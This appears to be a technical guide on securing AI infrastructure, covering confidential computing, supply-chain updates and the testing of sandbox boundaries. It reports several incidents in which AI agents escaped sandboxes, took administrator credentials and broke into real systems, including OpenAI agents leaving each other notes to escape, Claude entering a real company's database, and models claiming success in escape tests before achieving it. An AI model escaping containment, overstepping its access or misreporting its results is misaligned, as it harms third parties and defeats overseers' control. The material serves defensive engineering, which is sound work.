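The key service must also confirm that the processor and the GPU belong to the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could combine genuine reports from two different computers. In a 2025 talk covered by Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's publication, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser said the company was working on joint attestation for processors, GPUs, network devices and storage. He also said that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs supported confidential computing with only one GPU per virtual machine, while the newer Blackwell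 generation supports several. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs two 80 GB GPUs, so it depends on this multi-GPU support.

The host can still slow the virtual machine down, switch it off or give it an old copy of its disk. The model owner's administrators also keep their access if the software image contains a remote shell. On Kubernetes, a cluster administrator can open a shell inside the virtual machine despite the encryption, unless the software there refuses such requests from the cluster.

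### The cost in speed and visibility

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with and without the confidential VM and the GPUs' confidential mode.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with the recommended settings and patches | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
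| Inference on eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with unmodified software in an unfavourable mode | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

An operator with 100 GPUs would need about three more to make up for a 3% loss, but 67 more for a 40% loss. The large losses come mainly from the way software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a calculation took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, where it had to cross an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 such instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. The ratio fell to 1.04 when the program used a CUDA graph, which records the whole step in advance and submits it as one unit.

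Training loses more because GPUs exchange so much data, all of which they must encrypt. For the same reason, the researchers advise against spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs. Each GPU can also load weights at only about 10 GB a second, so the two GPUs in the earlier example would need at least seven seconds to receive 70 GB each.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they tested only one machine. They did not measure attestation, start-up time or traffic between servers. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, academic researchers Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found broadly similar losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs. The losses shrank as the server processed more requests together.

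Engineers also lose some performance tools in confidential mode. NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling, because a profiler could reveal protected data, and restricts the GPU's high-resolution timers. An operator should therefore find performance problems on an ordinary machine with test data before moving a model into a confidential VM.

### Attacks on the hardware's guarantees

Researchers have broken these protections several times since 2024, sometimes with software alone. Two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, became public in 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the processor's deterministic memory encryption, which produces the same encrypted value for identical data at the same address as long as the key stays the same. A full fix requires a new encryption engine in the processor, which no software update can supply.

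TEE.fail undermined attestation as well as secrecy. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), it exposed a certification key on Intel TDX. Someone with such a key could sign convincing evidence for an unprotected machine, and the key service would send that machine the key to the model's weights. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the attack got past a feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the host.

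*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that needs no physical access. Researchers used it to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The attack exploited flaws in how the chip's security processor decrypted its firmware and restricted access to the chip's permanent secrets. An attacker with the seed could make an outdated machine appear fully updated. A key service that protects valuable weights should therefore refuse attestation evidence from Milan processors, even if it shows current firmware.

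Other attacks start from the host's own software, the threat confidential VMs were designed to stop. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites Heckler, which broke confidential VMs in 2024, and TDXploit, a 2025 set of techniques against Intel TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, cites WeSee, another 2024 attack. Manufacturers can often repair such flaws with new firmware, so the key service should also require a recent version.

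*TEE Anchor* argues that well-guarded data centres resist the physical attacks, because an attacker has to install a device inside the server. This holds for outsiders and network intruders, but not for the provider, which employs the guards and which the confidential VM was supposed to remove from the trusted computing base. A confidential VM therefore protects well against a stolen administrator's account or a curious employee with no access to the building, but much less well against a provider that decides to attack its customer or that a government compels to do so. A company worried about such an attack should own its servers and control the building.

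### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. As Apple described it then, nobody, including its own staff, has privileged access to a running server. The servers use Apple's chips and a reduced operating system without remote shells, interactive debuggers or general-purpose logging. They can send out only the kinds of logs and measurements that Apple defined and reviewed in advance. They run only code that Apple has approved for the service, so an administrator can't install those tools later.

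A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's device receives the public keys of several servers, with signed evidence of the software each one is running.
2. The device checks this evidence against a public log that lists every version of the service's software. Apple can add versions to the log but can't quietly remove them.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it.
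4. A relay run by another company forwards the request and hides the device's internet address.
5. A server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the user's data.

Each server creates new encryption keys for its data disk whenever it restarts, so data from before the restart becomes unreadable. The relay makes it harder for an attacker to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Apple also photographs each server's components in detail, seals the server and fits a switch that detects tampering.

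Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service. A release with a hidden flaw would pass the device's check as long as it was in the public log. But Apple can't easily direct one user's requests to secret software, because the device would refuse to send them. Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can look for flaws, and it pays those who report serious ones.

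The service protects users' requests from Apple's staff, while a laboratory with valuable weights wants to protect its model from whoever runs the machines. The laboratory can still copy the most useful parts of the design, which are the lack of shells and the fixed log formats, and have its key service do the checking. Its engineers would then have to reproduce each failure on a separate test machine, because they could no longer log in to the one that failed. This would be a much greater burden for a research team whose software changes every day than for a team running a stable inference server.

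### Airlock's two confidential VMs

A confidential VM protects an agent from the host, but it also prevents the host from seeing what the agent is doing. If the supervisor, the program that enforces the agent's restrictions, runs in the same VM, an agent that takes over the kernel can disable it. Airlock (Abdollahi et al., November 2026) puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential VMs.

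In its threat model, the attacker controls the agent and the whole kernel beneath it. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious and cooperate with the agent. The design trusts Arm's hardware and firmware, the researchers' additions to the firmware, and all software in the supervisor's virtual machine. It also relies on the user to choose sensible policies.

The agent's file and network requests reach the supervisor through memory that the firmware makes available only to the two virtual machines, so the host doesn't handle them. Once the firmware accepts the rules for this arrangement, neither the agent nor the host can change them while the machines are running. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests.

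The researchers used a development board because no commercial processor yet had Arm's confidential computing features. Data moved between the two virtual machines at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits a second, 51–70% slower than between two programs in one virtual machine. Very short messages were slightly faster than before. The small loss in file performance reported earlier does not apply to programs that require each small change to be saved to disk immediately. Their throughput fell by 35%.

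The slower connection would barely affect most agents, since even 4.1 gigabits a second is about 500 MB a second. On 12 agent tasks, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%, and adding the agent ledger raised it to 95.0. In the two cases without the ledger, calls to the model took up more than 70% of the time. The comparison is rough because the agent took a different number of steps on each run, which is probably why disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock.

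Airlock's guarantees do not cover physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, denial of service, or mistakes in the agent's answers. They also do not cover misuse of approved services, so Airlock alone would not have prevented the Claude Cowork leak, in which the data went to an approved address. An agent may still signal to the host or another workload on the same machine through shared hardware, such as the processor's cache.

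The design also needs firmware changes that ordinary operators can't make. The researchers say a version for Intel or AMD processors would require those companies' cooperation, and that AMD's would be more difficult. They suggest a data processing unit could do the supervisor's job instead, an approach NVIDIA is promoting for its BlueField-4 units. For now, most operators can copy only the principle, by running the supervisor on a separate machine that the agent can't administer.

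### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation identifies the software that started but reveals little about how that software will behave, a common objection that Abdollahi and colleagues accept. They write that "Attestation does not prove that an agent is honest". It also does not prove that the software has stayed free of intruders since it loaded. A server with an undiscovered flaw has the same measurement before and after someone exploits it. The hash of a model's weights can confirm that they are the right weights, but nobody can tell from it what the model will do with a malicious document.

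The objection is correct, but it matters less if the operator attests the restrictions on the agent rather than the agent itself. A supervisor that compares requests with a list is far simpler than a language model, and people can review its code. Airlock's evidence covers the supervisor's software and the limits on the agent's connections, and its ledger adds the policies in force. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a travel website that receives a booking from an agent. The site could verify that a known policy confines the agent, even though it can't verify the agent's intentions.

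Operators can also make the software less likely to change after it starts by leaving out shells and installers, making the system disk read-only, and regularly replacing each machine with a new one that has to pass attestation again. The attestation measurement is only useful if somebody has examined the software it measures, and that examination depends partly on signed releases.

Releasing a key is hard to reverse. Once a virtual machine has decrypted the weights, the key service can refuse the machine's next request but can't remove the weights from its memory. If the operator later discovers a flaw in the approved software, it has to stop every machine running that software and may need the provider's help.

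## Controlling updates to images, models, drivers and firmware

Software that passes attestation may later turn out to have a serious flaw, so operators have to keep replacing parts of the boundary. They do this through an update pipeline, which builds, signs, distributes and installs new versions. The pipeline is an opening in the boundary that operators keep deliberately, and whatever arrives through it runs with the privileges of the component it replaces. A malicious GPU driver gets control of the host's kernel, while a malicious library in a sandbox's image gets only the sandbox's few permissions.

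An intruder who controls the update pipeline may not need to bypass any other safeguard. OpenAI reports that the agents that took over part of its cloud infrastructure in July 2026 also obtained credentials for the platform that builds and tests software for its sandbox environment.

### What arrives through the pipeline

| What changes | What a malicious version could do | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
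| Container image | Use the container's files, network access and credentials | Digest, signature and build record |
| Library | Act as the program that loads it | Exact version and hash, including for libraries that other libraries need |
| Model file | Change the model's answers and, in some formats, run code on the inference server | File format and signature |
| Evaluation task | Run code in the sandbox, or leave the model without a file it needs | That someone can solve the task with what it contains |
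| Orchestrator settings | Remove network rules or add permissions | A second person's review of the exact change |
| Accelerator driver | Read and alter the host's memory | Supplier's signature and compatibility with the firmware |
| Firmware | Control a chip beneath the operating system and survive a reinstallation | Supplier's signature and minimum permitted version |

Changes to settings can each look harmless, but security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, according to OpenAI. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents propose changes to a cluster as edits to a stored copy of its settings. Each change is then reviewed, recorded and reversible. The same rule suits human administrators.

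Some changes take effect without any installation. Podala Narasimha points out that whoever runs an outside tool server can rewrite a tool's description even after a customer has approved the tool. That description guides how the model uses the tool. An operator can store a hash of the approved description and block the tool if the text changes.

### A release from source to rollback

Suppose a company wants to install a new version of its inference server. A safe release goes through these steps:

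1. A second engineer reviews the source code and approves one exact version of it.
2. A build service compiles that version in a fresh environment with no internet access, using only libraries whose hashes the company has recorded.
3. The build service writes and signs a build record, which lists the source version, the libraries, the build settings and the digest of the finished image. A digest is a hash that identifies the image's exact contents.
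4. A separate signing service checks the record and signs the image.
5. The deployment settings name the image by its digest.
6. An admission rule checks the digest, signature and build record before the orchestration layer starts a container.
7. The orchestration layer installs the image on a few hosts, then on the rest.
8. If the new version fails, the operator returns to an older one that has no known serious flaw.

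Builds need isolation because build systems often run code that nobody has approved yet, to test it. In the July incident, according to OpenAI's report, an agent opened a draft change in one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and the build system ran code from the draft. The draft was never merged or released. A test job like this should have no access to signing keys or release credentials.

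SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework, grades how far others can rely on a build record. Its first build level requires the record to exist. At the second, a hosted build service produces and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write one on a laptop. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the code being built. A record can also describe a model if it lists the training code, datasets and starting checkpoint, although few training runs can be repeated exactly to confirm it.

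Operators identify images by digest, a hash of the contents, because anyone with write access to the registry can point the usual tag, such as "stable", at different contents. In July, one of OpenAI's agents used an exposed credential to add a tag to somebody else's image repository. The image that agents replaced in the package mirror's cache, described earlier, also kept its trusted name. If the settings name a digest, the container runtime hashes the image it receives and rejects it if the hash doesn't match.

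The admission rule covers only containers. The inference server has to check model files itself, and the host's boot process and kernel have to check drivers. If a company signs everything but checks only its images, its systems can still load tampered model files and drivers.

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad release. With 1,000 hosts, an operator might update 10 on Monday, 100 on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday. However, small stages can miss problems that appear only at scale. The telemetry service that took down OpenAI's clusters in 2024 would probably not have overwhelmed anything if it had run on only ten nodes.

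### Rolling back without restoring a flaw

The signature on an old release remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the release. An attacker who can't forge a new release can therefore try to install an old, genuine one. A hurried administrator may do the same by accident, because orchestration software usually keeps earlier versions available for rollback.

The remedy is to give each release a security number that goes up only when a release fixes a serious flaw. Each host accepts a release only if its signature is valid and its security number is at least the minimum still allowed.

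Suppose release 41 has security number 7 and contains a vulnerable library. Release 42 replaces the library and has number 8, but answers requests too slowly. If the operator has already raised *m* to 8, no host will accept release 41. The operator instead builds release 43, which combines the code of release 41 with the repaired library and also has number 8.

If the operator raises *m* before release 42 is known to work, there may be no working version to return to, but waiting too long leaves the vulnerable release installable. Building release 43 in advance avoids most of this problem. The operator should also store the minimum where neither the workload nor the host's ordinary administrators can lower it.

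Firmware updates need more caution because some chips record the minimum allowed version in fuses that nobody can reset. This prevents attackers from restoring old firmware, but also operators who need to undo a faulty update. Operators should test the new firmware on a few spare devices before raising the minimum version.

### Why some model files can run code

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. These instructions can include function calls, which run when the file is loaded. A malicious file can therefore run a command with the inference server's privileges. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, block most of these calls by default, but a program can turn that protection off.

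Safetensors is a newer format whose files contain a header and a block of numbers. The header gives the name, shape and position of each set of weights, and the loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function.

Loading a file in a data-only format can still be unsafe, because the program that reads it may have a flaw. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used dataset files to run commands on its workers. Some models also come with separate Python code or conversation templates, which need the same review as other software.

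Refusing pickle files is safer than scanning them for malicious instructions. According to a report on SecuritySenses, JFrog researchers found three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan, a pickle file scanner, that could let a malicious file pass. An operator who needs a model that exists only as a pickle file can load it once in a sandbox with no network access, save the weights as safetensors, and delete the sandbox.

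Neither format shows whether someone has altered the weights. A changed model could load safely and still give dangerous answers to certain prompts. A signature from the release process exposes changes made after signing. If a server can hash 2 GB a second, checking the 140 GB model in the earlier example takes only 70 seconds. The server must load the copy it checked, because a gap between check and use caused several of the GPU toolkit flaws described earlier.

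### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the package on March 24 to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The code searched for cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

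LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages about 40 minutes after they became available at 10:39 UTC. NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. In a later summary of a town hall meeting, LiteLLM (2026) says its team and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. LiteLLM advises treating installations up to 16:00 as possibly affected, and an operator checking old logs should use that longer window.

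The attack could reach anyone who installed LiteLLM during that time without pinning its version. Some had never chosen to install it, because agent frameworks and other tools can install it automatically. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, wrote in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious release could also spread to Kubernetes clusters. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image pinned its library versions.

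LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and reportedly used stolen credentials to get into LiteLLM's publishing pipeline. A scanner doesn't need publishing credentials, so keeping them separate from it in the build process would have limited what the attackers could steal.

LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It compared earlier releases with their source code and found them clean. On March 30 it released a new version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments.

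### What signing would have stopped

The attacker appears to have uploaded the LiteLLM packages directly, bypassing the official build process. Installers that required a signature only the official build could make would have rejected both versions. A build record would also have exposed them, since LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source repository. Neither measure would have helped users whose installers did not check signatures or build records.

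LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and recommends verifying them with the public key from one exact version of its source code. That stops an attacker from quietly replacing the key along with the image. But the signatures don't cover Python packages, which carried the malicious files in the March attack. The official Docker image was unaffected.

Signing also fails if the attacker controls the build or has the signing key, because the malicious release then gets a valid signature. Similarly, the key that agents stole from Artifactory in July meant that forged administrator credentials could have valid signatures. Signature checks can also fail. Because of an earlier flaw, Artifactory accepted a forged credential with an invalid signature and returned a valid credential.

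Signatures also don't protect against a vendor's unintentional flaws. The vulnerable versions of Artifactory were genuine JFrog releases, so even a perfect signing system would have allowed them to be installed. Finding and repairing such flaws depends on testing and on how quickly fixes reach users.

### From discovery to installation

OpenAI's agents used a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and later reported others. Matching the descriptions that the two companies published shows how long three of the flaws were in use before customers were told.

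| Flaw | Agents' first known use | JFrog's public notice | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users could obtain administrator credentials | June 26 | July 27 | 31 |
| Users could replace cached container images | July 9 | August 12 | 34 |
| A malicious package could run code on the server | July 13 | July 27 | 14 |

OpenAI blocked the first flaw on its rebuilt server before a public fix was available. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. "Fully patched" can only mean protected against the flaws known at the time, because agents reached the internet through a different flaw on July 8.

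JFrog argues in the same article that repair speed is now the most important factor in security. The company sells a cloud version of Artifactory that it patches itself, so the argument also favours its business. JFrog is right that slow repairs have become more dangerous, but even immediate patching would not have prevented the first use of unreported flaws, while removing the sandboxes' access to the server would have prevented it.

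Artifactory also needed repeated repairs. The July 27 notice listed 13 flaws, nine of them fixed in version 7.161.15. JFrog then disclosed 25 more flaws on August 12, four on August 25 and a critical one on August 28. A company that ran its own copy from the 7.161 series needed four upgrades in 32 days. HOL (2026) reports that US federal agencies had three days to act on the critical flaw once the government listed it on September 2. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists further patches on November 2 and 3.

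A fix can also exist for months before users receive it. Diario TI reports that the developers of Brotli, the compression tool mentioned earlier, fixed its flaw in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version until October 21. The next day, the security company Imperva said it had used the flaw to run code on an official image of Node.js, a common web server program that includes Brotli. Anyone who updated weekly could have been exposed to a working attack for days.

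Such cases may become more common. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a programme to help open-source maintainers, said AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws while many maintainers had no extra time to deal with the reports. Outside confirmation is slow too. For example, METR and Redwood Research had still not verified the OpenAI repairs in October.

### Patching a closed environment

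Every connection that brings in updates weakens a closed boundary, but an environment that receives no updates accumulates known flaws. Operators have three main ways to handle this conflict:

| Method | How updates arrive | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live updates | Each machine downloads them from the supplier | A permanent connection, through which a malicious release can arrive in minutes | Ordinary office and product systems |
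| Scheduled import | A checking station downloads and tests them, then passes approved files inside | Urgent fixes wait for the next import | Training, evaluation and inference clusters |
| Full replacement | The operator builds a new environment from approved parts and deletes the old one | Spare capacity, and any flaw in the parts returns | Short-lived sandboxes and recovery from an attack |

A checking station is a machine outside the closed environment that can reach suppliers but holds no credentials for the systems inside. It verifies signatures, records digests and installs each update in a test copy of the environment. Approved files then go to read-only storage, and the machines inside check the signatures again in case someone has taken over the station.

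The test copy should have no internet access, because some updates are built to rely on it. JFrog warned in *Artifactory 7.117.5 Self-Hosted* (2025) that this version would try to download resources from a public address during start-up and normal operation, and advised customers who blocked that address not to install it. An operator who discovered this only after installing it might have been tempted to open the firewall.

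A weekly import schedule delays a fix by 3.5 days on average and seven at most. One day of testing and two days of staged rollout bring the total to 6.5 days on average and 10 at most, which is far too slow for a flaw like the one in Brotli.

The delay can also keep out malicious releases. The malicious LiteLLM packages disappeared within hours, so an operator who waited a day before importing new versions would not have installed them. Ordinary updates should therefore wait a few days, while fixes for serious flaws should go through the same checks immediately. Until a fix is imported, the operator can often block the vulnerable function or change a setting. JFrog's temporary measure for the critical flaw in August required one new setting and a restart.

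Fully replacing a host's software removes anything an intruder left in it. After the July incident, OpenAI reinstalled the compromised machines and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. But a replacement built from the same software has the same undiscovered flaws, as happened with the package server OpenAI had rebuilt two weeks earlier. Replacing the software also leaves the host's firmware in place, so the operator has to check and update that separately.

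For most clusters, the best approach is to import updates on a schedule, with a fast route for urgent fixes, and to replace each sandbox completely when its session ends. Urgency should depend on who can reach the flaw. A flaw rated moderate may need action within hours if it is in a service that every sandbox can contact, while a worse flaw in a program that no workload or outsider can reach can usually wait for the next import.

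## Testing the boundary and stopping a workload that crosses it

Any update can change a setting that the boundary depends on, and a wrong setting often produces no error. The workload runs normally while a connection that should be closed stays open. In July 2026, Anthropic found that this had happened during security tests of its models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model reached the internet and broke into real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

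### An open connection that nobody noticed

All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic measure its models' hacking ability. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and Claude mostly assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise.

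In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company instead, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and identified all three incidents the next day. The open connection had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by July 30, and neither had detected the intrusions. Anthropic later said that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but that automated tools generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

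Both companies contributed to the failure. Irregular supplied the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which contained a false statement about the network and set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic says checking every internet route beforehand and watching the logs live would have exposed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. It is handling the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, but a contract should still name who runs the network check and who must see the result before a test begins.

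In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. The table matches the main practices to the July incidents.

| Practice | Problem in July that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify the sandbox's network restrictions before every evaluation | Nobody knew that the connection was open |
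| Have the model look for flaws in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision | None, because Claude did not need to break out |
| Confirm that each task has a solution | Two models looked elsewhere when they could not reach their targets |
| Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" | The prompt described the network incorrectly |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that exceeds its scope | The runs continued after Claude had reached real systems |

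The supervised escape attempt should take place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It can reveal weaknesses in the sandbox being tested, but because it runs offline, it can't reveal an open connection in the environment that testers will actually use. An operator also needs to check that environment for open connections.

If the network is misconfigured, an instruction to stay off the internet still makes sense, but a claim that there is no internet becomes false and may mislead the model, and neither blocks a connection. For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

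### A test procedure in five steps

An operator can test most boundaries in this order:

1. Before every run, try each forbidden connection from inside the workload's environment.
2. Try to reach the outside through each permitted service.
3. In a separate copy of the environment, disable one layer at a time and check that the others hold.
4. Repeat these tests after every change.
5. Trigger the stop mechanism and measure how long the workload keeps running.

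The connection test has to use the same host, image, credentials and network rules as the workload. A test from an engineer's laptop, or from a similar sandbox elsewhere, can pass even when the workload can still reach a forbidden destination. The operator can take the forbidden destinations from the component list, including an outside web server, the cloud metadata service, the Kubernetes API server and other tenants' sandboxes. The test should cover DNS, IPv4 and IPv6.

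The test should also include one connection that is supposed to work. If that one fails too, the test program itself is probably broken, and the other failures don't show that the boundary blocked anything. The operator should use its own machine as the outside web server and read that machine's log, because from inside the sandbox a blocked request can look the same as one that got out and received no answer.

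With 50 destinations, a two-second limit on each attempt and ten attempts at a time, the test takes about ten seconds. If a forbidden connection succeeds, the orchestration layer should refuse to start the run. The test should be repeated during long runs, since somebody may change a rule after the first check.

Direct connection tests would not have found the route through OpenAI's package server, because the sandboxes were allowed to contact it. In the second step, the operator asks each permitted service to fetch a harmless page from the outside test machine, or to look up a name that only the operator's DNS server can answer. If the service can reach another internal service, the operator repeats the test from there. This finds misconfigured routes and routes that work as designed, but not routes that depend on an unknown software flaw, which take an attacker's skills to discover.

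Each layer needs its own test because a test of the whole boundary can't show how many layers work. If the host's firewall blocks everything, nobody will notice that the firewall at the cluster's edge permits everything. These tests should run on a copy of the environment that contains no real data or credentials, with an extra boundary around it in case the remaining layers fail.

| What the testers disable | What should still work |
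|---|---|
| Restrictions on the container | The virtual machine and the host's firewall |
| The virtual machine, by giving the tester control of the host | The edge firewall and the limits on the host's credentials |
| The proxy's rules | The edge firewall's list of destinations |
| Monitoring | Every restriction on files and networks |
| Network restrictions, with only a test machine in reach | Monitoring and the automatic stop |

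Changes that call for new tests include a new image, a restored backup, an edited network rule, a replacement host and a more capable model, even if nothing else is different. OpenAI's rebuilt package server still let sandboxes create folders without logging in, which a repeated test with harmless markers could have found before agents did. The same test would probably have missed the unknown flaw that let the agents back onto the internet.

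To test the stop mechanism, the operator should perform a forbidden but harmless action and let the system respond, rather than press the stop button. This checks the whole chain, from the sensor that detects the action to the program that ends the run. The response time should be measured up to the workload's last packet, which may be sent some time after the control panel shows that the run has ended.

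### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an operator tests a boundary in 300 runs and nothing gets out. If the true failure rate is *p* per run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The operator can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.5% is still quite possible, because it would produce 300 clean runs about 22% of the time.

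A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs:

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 100,000 later runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 10 |

This calculation requires the runs to be independent, and repeated tests of a setting rarely are. A firewall rule produces the same result every time, so 300 attempts on one host are little better than one. If an operator spreads the 300 runs over ten hosts, and each host is either correctly configured or not, there are only ten observations. If all ten hosts pass, about 26% of all hosts could still be faulty. Testing more hosts once each would be far more informative.

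An adaptive workload also violates the assumption that every run has the same chance of failure. An agent can change its approach after a failed attempt, and it may learn from other runs. OpenAI's agents left each other notes on the package server, so once one agent found a route out, later escapes became much more likely. The chance of failure also depends on the task, so 300 runs in which the model could finish its work by normal means are weak evidence about a run in which it can't.

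Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that models did better on SandboxEscapeBench, the container escape test described earlier, when they had larger token budgets, because they tried more commands in each attempt. Hints about the weakness also helped some models. A boundary that holds against a model with a small budget may therefore fail when that model has a larger one. Some models reported success before achieving it, so the tester should check the result directly.

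In those tests, published in March 2026, no model completed the tasks that required kernel-level exploits. By October, OpenAI's agents had combined flaws to escape from virtual machines. The two sets of tests differ too much to measure progress, but last year's model failing to escape is weak evidence that this year's model will fail too.

In six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a model got out and broke into something. The misconfigured connection was equally open in runs where Claude never tried it, so the boundary was missing in more runs than these six.

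### Two layers that fail for the same reason

Operators add layers because one may work when another fails. If each of two layers fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same run about once in a million runs.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a stolen administrator's account. With *p* as each layer's failure rate and *s* as the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is:

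*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)² = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

Both layers fail together in about one in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. An operator with 100,000 runs a year should expect about ten joint failures a year instead of one every ten years. A third layer would hardly help if the same stolen account could disable it too.

If shared causes account for a hundredth of failures instead of a tenth, the figure falls to about one in 91,000. To get a similar improvement without reducing shared causes, the operator would have to make both layers ten times more reliable, and giving the edge firewall its own administrators is often cheaper.

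In the July incidents, one misunderstanding made two of Anthropic's layers wrong, the network settings and the prompt. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access because the company believed the network settings were correct. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released products, because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that running without them is safe only if the containment works, which it did not in these tests.

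OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident, writing that controls must be "robust and independent of one another" in prevention, detection and mitigation. Layers are unlikely to be completely independent against a skilled attacker, because an agent that can defeat one is probably better than average at defeating the next. Tests with one layer disabled help because they measure how the second layer performs after the first has failed.

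### How OpenAI attacked copies of its own environment

In October 2026, OpenAI described in detail how it red-teamed its research environment, with teams of AI agents playing the attacker. The agents cooperated and worked in parallel. According to Tom's Hardware, they ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model.

OpenAI built isolated copies of the research infrastructure for the agents to attack, and gave them source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other isolated environments. In further tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner layers had already failed. An agent started outside its sandbox and beyond the monitors, with full control of its host, and tried to reach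 the internet.

The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, which is a serious effort. But a token count measures how much work the agents did, not how many independent attempts they made, so nobody can convert it into a failure rate. Besides the software flaws described earlier, the agents found misconfigured services that OpenAI ran itself, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

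DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the agents to look for vulnerabilities and gave some of them source code. The results therefore show what capable agents can do when they try, with more help than most attackers would have, but not how often a model doing ordinary work would attempt an escape. This bias is appropriate for judging a boundary, because an operator wants to know what happens when a model does try.

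A more important limitation is that the test uses a copy. This protects the real environment, but the test will miss errors that exist only in the real one, like the open connection in Irregular's machines. OpenAI would still need to test connections in the live environment before each run.

Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. This may be because the repairs worked or because the agents ran out of ideas. An operator can check by bringing in different testers, such as a new model or a human team, to see whether the number of findings rises again. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today.

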